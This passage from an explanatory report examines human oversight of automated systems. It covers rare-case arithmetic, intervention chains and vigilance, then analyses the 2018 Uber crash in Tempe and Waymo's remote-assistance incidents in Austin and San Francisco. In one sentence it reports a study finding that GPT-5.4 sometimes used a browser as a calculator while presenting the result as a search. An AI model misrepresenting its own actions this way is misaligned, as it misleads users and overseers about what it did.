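# Human Intervention in Rare Failures of Automated Systems: Incidents, Audits and Planning

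## What rare cases are and what people are expected to do about them

Automated systems now drive taxis, process flight plans, assess benefit claims, scan school camera footage for guns and write software. They handle most situations without help. For the rest, their operators rely on people to notice or be told that something has gone wrong, and to fix it. A lift in an office building illustrates the terms used to describe this arrangement.

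A lift runs thousands of times a month with no attendant. A passenger steps out, and the doors close on the strap of his rucksack, which is too thin for the door sensor to detect. This is a *rare case*, a situation that a system seldom or never met in design, training or testing, and may handle wrongly. Suppose the building employs a guard to watch the lift cameras and stop the lift in an emergency. Her job is *human oversight*, the assigned work of monitoring an automated system and intervening to limit harm, and she is the *overseer*. Pressing the stop button would be an *intervention*, an act that changes what the system does or undoes its effect. If the lift itself detected the fault and alerted her to decide what to do, that would be a *handover*, in which the system passes a decision or control to a person. A lift standing still with its doors open is in its *safe state*, the condition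 a system falls back to when it cannot continue, which designers choose to minimise harm while people respond. The *time budget* is the time between the first sign of trouble and the last moment when intervention can still prevent harm. Here it starts when the doors close on the strap and ends when the lift moves off, perhaps two seconds later.

A guard watching a wall of screens will not reliably press a button within two seconds, so the passenger depends entirely on the door sensor, even though the building formally has human oversight.

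### Rare for whom

People who build driverless cars usually call rare cases "edge cases". Phil Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* defines an edge case as anything scarce in, or missing from, the data a car's software learned from, whether or not a passer-by would find it unusual. High-visibility vests are common, but they are an edge case for a car whose training data left out roadworks. Koopman's team once found a perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones.

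A car trained on dry and wet roads may have no good response to a damp road, and none at all to a flood. More data of the right kind would help with both. It helps less with events that are part of ordinary life but too infrequent to appear in the data. Koopman compares these to winning the Powerball grand prize, which has odds of about 1 in 292 million. A record of a million tickets will almost certainly not include a grand prize winner, the outcome that matters most. Severe crashes are similarly rare per mile driven.

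Other rare cases are new combinations of ordinary features. Any good training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but the right response depends on how they are combined. If a person is resting a hand on a stop sign's pole that is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they mean to, and go. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Fifty ordinary features yield 19,600 different sets of three and 230,300 sets of four, and a street has far more than fifty features. Situations that are each very unlikely can therefore add up to a serious risk.

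Koopman concludes that more training will probably not solve the problem in the foreseeable future, and that driverless-car companies hired remote helpers for this reason. This is an engineer's judgment rather than a measurement, and he grants that the practical question is whether developers can catch enough of these cases to make the remaining risk tolerable. The problem also affects systems that follow fixed rules, which the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's institutions, counts as automated decision-making. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives the example of a welfare eligibility system processing a claim in which income records conflict with the declared income, or in which nobody has documented the applicant's hardship.

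### The arithmetic of scale

If an agency's system makes 10 million decisions a year and 1 in 100,000 needs a person to intervene, the agency has 100 rare cases a year. If its overseers miss 30% of them, 30 people a year receive a wrong decision that nobody stops, even though the system is right 99.999% of the time without help. A *miss* is a real problem that someone passes as normal, and a *false alarm* is a normal case that someone treats as a problem.

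Testing will probably not reveal these cases beforehand. The chance that a test of n decisions contains at least one case of probability p is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a pilot of 10,000 decisions at the agency, the chance is about 10%. Similarly, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) write in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that a chatbot failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The mismatch is usually far worse. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

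The rate of 1 in 100,000 would itself be an estimate, and such estimates can be badly wrong. Most of the forecasts by Williams and colleagues were within a factor of two to five of the rates they later measured. Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often the model used a web browser as a calculator while presenting the result as a search. They predicted 1.7 instances per 100,000 conversations and found 35.2. If the agency's estimate were too low by the same factor, it would have about 2,100 rare cases and 630 misses.

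A 30% miss rate is probably not too pessimistic, because people overlook more targets when targets are scarce, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of them on average. These were undergraduates working without feedback, so the figure does not carry over to trained staff, but the agency's rare cases are ten thousand times scarcer than those cells. Majority votes of seven students missed more cancerous cells than individual students did. If each person is right with probability p, a majority of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is lower than p whenever p is below one half.

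Someone also has to check the decisions. At 30 seconds each, checking all 10 million would take some 83,000 hours, the work of about fifty full-time staff, so the agency will want software that picks out suspicious cases. If the software flags 1% of decisions, the overseers will receive 100,000 flags, of which at most 100 will be real, so there will be at least 999 false alarms for each real case. If the real cases were spread evenly, there would be about two a week, but many may arrive together. Koopman warns, for example, of a power cut that sends a whole fleet of driverless cars to its remote helpers at once.

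All this assumes that cases needing a person are rare. According to the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm has a faulty design and should not be used until its makers have dealt with the risks.

### Five steps, and a clock

An intervention has to get through five steps:

1. Someone or something notices the problem.
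2. The right person hears of it.
3. That person understands what is happening.
4. That person has the authority and the means to act.
5. The act takes effect.

Chemical plants have long worked with a version of this chain. In guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), an alarm that protects against a major accident consists of a sensor, the alarm itself, the operator's response and the equipment that carries out the response. An operator who responds correctly but turns a jammed valve has not intervened. The HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* credits the lower of its two classes of such alarms with cutting risk by a factor of 10 at most, so a plant that relies on one should expect the chain to fail at least once in every ten times it is needed.

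People who are present when an automated system fails may not notice the failure. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent, a program that writes and edits code by itself. In some tasks, the agent's code broke a requirement but passed the available checks. The instructions had explained that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 of 71 of these defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to do so, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

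The second step often depends on the system handing over unusual cases, which the EDPS lists as a false assumption. Many systems have no way to do this even when they register high uncertainty, and Koopman adds that machine learning tends to be overconfident in unusual cases. The person who takes over can also lack the information needed to understand the situation. A remote helper who connects to a stopped car may need to know whether the pedestrian on the ground tripped or was hit, and whether the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back, but a live camera view shows neither. People can also have no authority to intervene. When England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual had set up an external advisory group but gave it no power to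 change how the algorithm was applied.

Losses at successive steps compound. The agency's overseers notice 70 of their 100 rare cases. If each of the other four steps works 95% of the time, and the steps fail independently, about 57 of those 70 cases end in effective action. About 43 cases therefore go wrong, not just the 30 that the overseers missed.

The whole chain also has to finish in time. The condition is simple:

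time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time budget

Here the time to notice includes the time it takes to reach the right person. Before building anything, process engineers estimate how long an operator would have to respond. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) divides the gap between the alarm setting and the equipment's limit by the speed at which the reading moves. One compressor in the study normally runs at 62°C, sounds its alarm at 80°C and has a limit of 120°C. If the temperature rose by 4°C a minute (an invented rate), the operator would have ten minutes. The industry guideline used in the study recommends at least 20 to 30 minutes for a person to detect, understand, decide and act. The three emergencies simulated, including this one, left much less time than that, so the study concluded that the alarms did not count as effective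 protection. Setting the alarm at 70°C would add two and a half minutes at the invented rate, but it would also cause more false alarms because 70°C is closer to the normal running temperature. Large numbers of alarms also use up the time they are meant to provide. The HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* reports that staff at the Milford Haven refinery faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the 1994 explosion there.

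A moving car cannot wait for a remote helper, who Koopman estimates may need tens of seconds or longer to grasp a complex scene. At 50 km/h, a car covers nearly 280 metres in twenty seconds. Remote help can therefore work only if the car first reaches a safe state on its own, which extends the time available from seconds to minutes. In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, Koopman calls this a "safe holding pattern" and gives as examples pulling to the side of the road, circling in mid-air and cutting power to a machine's moving parts. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 specialist seminar edited by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, leaves open whether a driverless vehicle can always reach a safe state, and what the term could mean for software that matches job applicants to posts. Suspending a benefit payment, for example, is safe for the treasury but may be ruinous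 for the family waiting for it.

### Before, during or after

People can step in at three moments. When each action needs approval, the system waits, and the overseer can take as long as they like to decide. This takes attention, which people try to save. A study by Anthropic of its coding agent, Claude Code, found that new users let the agent act without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%, according to figures that CFA UK, a society of investment professionals, passed on to its members. The experienced users also interrupted more often when something looked unusual, as Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports. They had moved from approval to monitoring with the power to interrupt, in which the system carries on unless someone stops it and the time to respond is counted from the first sign of trouble.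 Many organisations use something in between. Of 86 deployed agent systems in a survey that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites, 68% run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes.

Review afterwards cannot prevent the first harm, so it is useful where someone can still reverse the decision or correct the system before the next one. Random checks also catch few misses. The EDPS checklist suggests auditing a fixed share of the decision log, for example 10%. At the agency, a random 10% sample would mean re-reading a million decisions, which would include about three of the 30 misses. An appeal from the person affected is a much better way to locate a miss.

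*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a definition of human oversight that covers all three, along with a template for documenting oversight arrangements. It defines oversight of an AI system as a "deliberate human activity with the goal of sufficiently mitigating risks" when the system is used for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. Technology may support them, and the work is often spread across an organisation. Under the definition's last clause, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. This clause is the hardest to meet, and it is the only one the lift guard does not satisfy.

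Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding levels of effectiveness. *Handover* requires people to take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. *Error detection* requires them to find faulty behaviour themselves and decide whether to override it. *Synergy* requires them to override faulty behaviour and leave correct behaviour alone, well enough that person and system together do better than either would alone.

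The agency's figures show how hard synergy is to achieve. Its overseers correct at most 70 wrong decisions a year. If they can override any decision and wrongly overturn just 1 in 100,000 of the sound ones, they add about 100 errors a year. Unless the 70 errors they corrected were much more serious than the 100 they added, the agency would have done better without overseers.

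## Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018: a human monitor who was not watching

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system. Uber paid an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to watch the road and the system from the driver's seat and take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone.

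The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the sequence of events from the car's records. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives timings for the software's actions and also for the human monitor's, because Uber had a camera pointed at her.

### The last six seconds

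| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | No detection yet | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects an object about 107 metres ahead; labels it a vehicle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Relabels it "other", meaning unknown, and treats it as stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
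| 2.6 | Relabels it a bicycle, first stationary, then travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Relabels it "other", stationary and partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Relabels it a bicycle in the car's path; registers an emergency and starts a one-second delay before braking | Looking down |
| About 1 | Delay continues | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Delay ends; sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
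| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel, at 63 km/h |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software used the labels to predict where objects would go. It combined an object's past positions with a goal typical of its type, so it predicted, for example, that a vehicle would continue along its lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the past positions. It treated unknown objects as stationary because they had no goal. While Herzberg walked across the road, the software kept registering a new object that was either standing still or moving along the next lane. Even the right label might not have saved her, because Uber had not given pedestrians the goal of crossing a road away from a crosswalk. The software could predict such a crossing only by tracking someone continuously as a pedestrian.

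Jaywalking is common. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The case was rare only in Koopman's sense that the software was not equipped to handle it. Uber trained its operators for jaywalkers on a closed course with motorised dummies, but did not prepare the car for them.

The software also delayed emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. It did not alert the operator when this delay began. Uber defined an emergency as any situation that required a deceleration above 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. If braking within those limits could still prevent the collision after the delay, the car braked as hard as they allowed. If not, the car sounded an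 alert and slowed down gently, without braking harder to reduce the force of the impact.

The one-second delay was one problem, and Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up was another. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. If the brakes could have slowed the car at 7 m/s² immediately, braking from that moment would have cut the impact speed from 63 km/h to about 28 km/h. Under Uber's limit, the car would still have hit Herzberg at roughly 50 to 55 km/h.

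The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber had set them to switch off whenever its system was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but Thatcham Research in Britain repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy and found that the standard car either avoided it or slowed down a great deal. The factory system would probably have saved Herzberg's life even with nobody watching the road. In Volvo's simulation, the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's software registered an emergency, so the two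 systems differed mainly in what they would do next.

### How much time the operator had

Uber's software took 4.4 of the 5.6 seconds between detection and impact to register a danger, then held off the brakes for another second. It alerted Vasquez 0.2 seconds before impact. Earlier in the trip, she had taken manual control three seconds after an alert that the system was disengaging. She might have reacted faster in an emergency, but no one can hear an alert, look, understand and brake in 0.2 seconds. The design could meet the timing condition only if the operator spotted the danger before the software did.

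Vasquez could have seen Herzberg. The NTSB found a clear line of sight from the moment the car detected Herzberg, and street lights lit most of the crossing. Four days after the crash, a police officer driving the same car at night could see a colleague in dark clothes with a bicycle from 194 metres away. The officer had an easier task than Vasquez, driving at 8 km/h and looking for a pedestrian.

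When the system first detected Herzberg, the car was still coming out of a curve, where drivers tend not to look beyond their own lane. It reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, with Herzberg about 74 metres ahead. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight, or within 3.5 seconds of the first detection. The agency therefore concludes that the operator had two to four seconds to notice and respond, and that this would probably have been enough.

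The estimate looks cautious because it appears to deduct the full 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop, though a braking car covers only about half the distance it would have covered at full speed in that time. At the deceleration the police calculated for that road, the car would have stopped in about 22 metres. An operator could therefore have waited roughly 2.6 seconds after reaching the straight before braking, minus the short time brakes take to engage. Even a late reaction would have reduced the speed of the impact. Vasquez looked up with one second left and had almost no chance of avoiding the collision.

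### One operator and few checks

When Vasquez began her training in 2017, each of Uber's test cars carried two people. One sat at the wheel and watched the road, while the other logged unusual events on a laptop from the passenger seat. In September and October 2017, Uber replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet on the dashboard and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed the company to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people.

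The NTSB criticised this change because it removed a second person who might have spotted a hazard or reminded the driver of her duties, and because it gave the driver a task that required looking away from the road. A colleague in the next seat would also have made it much harder for her to stream television for a whole shift.

Every car had a camera facing the driver, so Uber could have checked what its operators did when they were alone. Supervisors said they rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible offence. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. If so few checks found 18 offenders, phone use was probably common, and Uber had reason to suspect this before the crash.

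Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings. Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. On the night of the crash, she looked down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at the speed limit to travel more than 500 metres. It happened one lap before the crash, on the same stretch of road. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, so even a short clip of the drive would have shown that she was not watching the road. Without a review of her recordings, it is unknown whether she did the same on earlier shifts.

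No one at Uber's self-driving unit had safety as their only job. The head of operations was also the safety manager but had no experience in safety management, and the unit had no formal safety plan.

### Why people are bad at watching

In 1943, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth why its radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the laboratory test he built to find out. Observers watched a pointer move around a blank white dial, one step a second for two hours, and had to report when it occasionally jumped two steps. It made 12 double jumps in each half-hour, 45 seconds to ten minutes apart, so about one movement in 150 was a target. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then declined more slowly. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*.

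Mackworth also found that an interruption, such as a telephone call or a half-hour break, could reduce or remove the decline, as could feedback on performance, according to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025). Urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a later experiment, breaks of 30 seconds every five minutes markedly reduced the decline.

Most of Uber's precautions were of the kind that did not work. It banned phones and told operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, but gave them little feedback on how well they were watching. It required a break only after four and a half hours of continuous driving. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* points out that how soon and how far attention declines depends on the demands of the task. A driver in a city has more to look at than someone watching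 a blank dial, so Mackworth's half-hour cannot be taken as a safe limit for test drivers.

Psychologists still disagree about what declines. Many of them use signal detection theory, which treats each observation as a noisy amount of evidence that a target is present. An observer's sensitivity is

d′ = (average evidence with a target − average evidence without one) / standard deviation

The observer reports a target when the evidence passes a threshold, called the criterion. Detections can fall because the observer's sensitivity (d′) drops, making targets harder to tell apart from everything else, or because the observer raises the criterion and reports only the obvious ones. In 1963, one pair of researchers found a stricter criterion and no loss of sensitivity, while another pair found a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate show that the conflict continued for decades. They also point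 to a third explanation from 1963, that observers stop attending to the display for a while, which can look like a mixture of the other two in the data. Some recent studies reviewed by Hemmerich and colleagues found that only a stricter criterion and lapses of attention reliably predicted the decline in detections.

How an employer should respond depends on why an overseer failed to report a problem. An overseer who has stopped looking, as Vasquez had, needs a break or a device that tracks her gaze. One who sees problems but hesitates to report them may need to know that false alarms will not count against her.

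Her case is an imperfect example of the vigilance decrement because she was watching television, whereas Mackworth's observers were trying to do their job. The NTSB uses the broader idea of *automation complacency*, which means monitoring a system too little, typically because it seldom fails. It cites research dating back to 1982 that found people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the system driving. Each uneventful trip was misleading evidence that looking away was safe. This resembles the prevalence effect in the experiment with blood cell images, although the participants in that experiment were looking at the images.

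The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave operators the rest, which tends to include the hardest ones. The machine also takes over the routine work through which operators kept up their skills and followed the state of the process. When the machine fails, they have to handle an unusual situation with less practice than they had before automation. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

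Half of this argument fits Tempe. Vasquez lacked *situation awareness*, the knowledge of what is around, what it means and what is about to happen. A driver who has been watching the road already knows that someone is crossing and only has to act. Vasquez had to find Herzberg, recognise her and work out where she was going, and almost a second passed between Vasquez looking up and first moving the wheel. Lost skill does not explain the delay, because she had to brake, which any driver can do, and the NTSB ruled out inexperience as a factor. Lost skill matters more when the takeover itself is difficult, as when an autopilot disconnects and leaves the pilots to fly by hand.

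### Who takes the blame

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, a felony that carries at least a year in prison, according to Scripps News. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). Prosecutors did not charge Uber.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this kind of outcome after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation, even though the operator had limited control over what the technology did. An Observer column with almost the same title, *Moral crumple zones*, places the Uber driver in this position, along with the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of a crashed Air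 France aircraft.

There is a good case against applying the idea to Vasquez. She could have taken control at any moment by touching the brake or the wheel. Uber had trained her for at least three weeks, including in how to look out for jaywalkers, and had told her not to use a phone. Arizona law also forbids drivers to watch television. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her bag and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the records contradicted both statements. Watching the road was the main thing Uber paid her to do, so it is hard to argue that she bears no responsibility for failing to do it.

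The disagreement is about what counts as control. Vasquez had full control of the car in the sense that she could stop it, but not over the decisions that made her the only safeguard: the disabled emergency braking, the silent one-second delay and the empty passenger seat. The NTSB, whose job is to find causes and not to assign blame, gave the probable cause as her failure to monitor the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

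Vasquez's responsibility does not reduce Uber's. Although a court had to decide what she deserved, a company that wants to prevent the next crash has to ask what would have prevented this one even with an inattentive operator, since it will sometimes have one. Uber had already dismissed nine people for using their phones, and this did not stop Vasquez from using hers.

### What Uber and the regulators changed

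Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 40 km/h. The changes covered both the car and the people in it:

- The Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, after engineers changed the frequency of Uber's radars and set rules for which system had priority.
- Uber's own software lost its one-second delay, braked even when it could only soften a collision, and could build up braking force four times as fast.
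- The software kept an object's past positions when its label changed, and treated crossing away from a crosswalk as something pedestrians do.
- Each car again carried two people, and a new camera sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds.
- Drivers spent no more than four hours per shift at the wheel, with a compulsory break after two.

Uber then simulated the crash with the new software, which identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber ran this test itself, on a case it had already studied closely, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar one. The camera addresses the most obvious problem, but it measures where the driver's eyes point, and people can also make mistakes while paying attention. A two-hour stretch at the wheel is still four times as long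 as Mackworth's observers worked before their performance declined. The NTSB found that the second operator and the monitoring only began to address Uber's poor oversight.

Regulators did less. The crash strongly influenced the guidance that Pennsylvania, where Uber resumed testing, published in July 2018. Companies wanting to test above 40 km/h had to put a second operator in the front seat or give a single operator enhanced training. Applying for a permit was voluntary, although all six companies testing in the state had applied. At the federal level, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but did not require or evaluate them. By the time of the NTSB report, 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require the assessments and check whether they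 include adequate monitoring of operators.

Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. The state later set up an institute to study automated vehicles but did not change its rules for test cars with someone inside. In November 2019, any other developer could still test there as Uber had, with one operator and nobody checking whether that operator was watching the road.

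## Waymo's remote helpers, 2025 and 2026: one wrong answer and one overload

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. When a car encounters an ambiguous situation, it can send a question to a person in an office, possibly on another continent. This is called *remote assistance*. The person gives information or advice while the car continues to drive itself, unlike in remote driving, where the person steers and brakes.

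Waymo's remote helpers do not have to watch an uneventful road for hours, so the decline in vigilance that affects test drivers matters less. Remote help depends on the car requesting it when it should, the helper answering correctly, and enough helpers being free. On 12 January 2026, a helper in Michigan gave a wrong answer about a school bus in Austin, Texas. Three weeks earlier, during a power cut in San Francisco, so many cars requested help at once that some stood in junctions waiting for a reply.

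### How remote assistance works

The car starts every request for help. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site where traffic cones stand in an unusual pattern and the car requests help identifying which lane they close. The helper sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video. Some requests need only an answer. For others, the helper marks a lane as closed, tells the car to use a particular lane or proposes a path.

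The software keeps working on the problem while it waits and, according to Waymo, usually solves it before anyone replies. It also checks a helper's proposed path against what its sensors show. In one of Waymo's videos, a car delays taking a helper's route because a cyclist is about to cross it.

Waymo's helpers respond to requests from cars but do not monitor the cars. Software assigns each request to a free helper with the right certification. This saves labour, but a car that misreads a scene without detecting any uncertainty may never request help, in which case no helper intervenes.

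Most of what the public knows about staffing comes from a US Senate inquiry. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions to seven companies. All seven refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, 2026). Aurora, a driverless-truck company, answered only that the frequency "varies" (Interiano, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, 2026).

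Waymo was more open about its workforce. It told Markey in its own letter that about 70 helpers are on duty at any time for a fleet of some 3,000 cars, or about one helper for every 43 cars. About half work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest in two cities in the Philippines. A reply takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time the helper needs to look and respond. Waymo did not give the worst-case time, which Markey had also requested. It also withheld the number of requests and any record of crashes or near misses in which a helper played a part.

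Markey's office was especially worried about *latency*, the time a signal takes to travel between car and helper. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds for the company's US offices and 250 for those abroad. Markey's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. For a car that is standing still and waiting for an answer, a tenth of a second matters much less than the time it takes to reach a free helper and for the helper to understand the scene. The companies have published very little about either delay.

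Waymo trains and certifies helpers separately for each type of request and retrains them every six months. It measures their performance by correctness and handling time. A helper who makes a mistake loses certification at once and needs more training to get it back. In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme and confirmed that it followed the industry's guide to best practice.

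### A wrong answer in Austin

The best account of the Austin incident is the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 on a clear, dry morning, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms, the signs that swing out from the driver's side, were extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus with these signals on and to remain stopped.

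An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car drove past, in the lane to the Waymo's right. A helper in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none hit anyone.

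The NTSB has not yet determined why the helper answered "No" or why the car acted on the answer. It has not published what the helper's screen showed, how long the helper took to answer or whether they rewound the video. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reported that the passing cars prompted the Waymo's question, but the NTSB gives only the order of events.

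Markey's office asked whether the helper had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated pictures. Neither seems likely to explain the wrong answer. The helper worked in Michigan, and Waymo's helpers without US licences are in the Philippines. The stop arms were still out when the car drove off, so a picture from a fraction of a second earlier would have shown much the same scene.

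The office's other question, why the car followed unsafe advice, is harder to dismiss. Waymo says its cars can reject a helper's suggestions, and that it tests with every software release whether they refuse unsafe paths. A car can check a path for obstacles, but if it asks whether a bus's signals are active because it cannot tell, it has little to check the answer against. The ability to reject advice therefore protects much better against a path that would hit a cyclist than against a wrong fact. The helper in Michigan formally only gave advice, but that one-word answer probably decided what the car did.

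Two of the five steps of an intervention went well, since the car detected that it was uncertain and its question reached someone who could answer it. The helper then misunderstood the scene or misreported it. There was no need to hurry, because the car had already stopped and could have stayed where it was until the bus left.

### A fix that depended on the answer

Waymo had told regulators a month earlier that it had fixed its cars' behaviour around school buses. Media reports had led NHTSA to open an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), on 17 October 2025. By late November, Austin's school district had documented 19 violations. In one, according to a district letter quoted by Michigan Public (2025), the car passed the bus while a pupil was still in the road.

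The district asked Waymo to stop operating during the times pupils board and leave buses. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it would comply. Waymo refused the district's request. In December it recalled 3,067 cars, which for software means recording a defect with the regulator and sending out an update. Waymo had already installed the update between 5 and 17 November and said it had "meaningfully improved" performance, as Shepardson (2025) reported in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*.

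The defect was that the old software could give more weight to getting out of traffic's way than to staying stopped for the bus. The remedy in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* gives priority to staying stopped if the bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. That rule works only if the software has correct information about the lights and the arm. In January, the helper's "No" may have signaled to the software that the rule did not apply. If so, the remedy could have worked as Waymo designed it without keeping the car stopped.

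On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 cars. The agency will also look for the causes of the incidents, most of which happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The NTSB has described a helper's answer only for the January incident, so it would be wrong to blame remote assistance for the whole series.

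Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, responded to the NTSB's investigation by saying that none of the incidents had involved a collision. He was confident that Waymo's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* reported. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman uses what he calls a back-of-the-envelope analysis to put the cars' violation rate at perhaps ten times that of human drivers. Neither claim has enough data behind it to settle the question. Human drivers are a low standard for comparison, though, since five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street were ordinary passenger cars.

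Koopman's argument about repeated offences is stronger. Only about 2% of the human drivers caught by Austin's bus cameras are caught again. A human driver with dozens of violations would probably have lost their licence, whereas Waymo kept operating while it tried successive fixes. Koopman points out that the company could have put safety drivers in the cars, or avoided school buses by using the apps that track them.

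### Why attentive people misjudge rare cases

The helper in Michigan may have been careless, but careful people also make this kind of mistake. Signal detection theory helps to explain why.

Here the evidence is how active a bus's signals look in the pictures, and glare, distance or a poor angle makes it noisy. On a scale where inactive buses average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, active buses average d′, the helper's sensitivity. The helper answers "yes" above a threshold x. If the noise follows a normal distribution,

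miss rate = Φ(x − d′)

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(x)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. A higher threshold means more misses and fewer false alarms. Only greater sensitivity, for example from a sharper picture, can reduce both.

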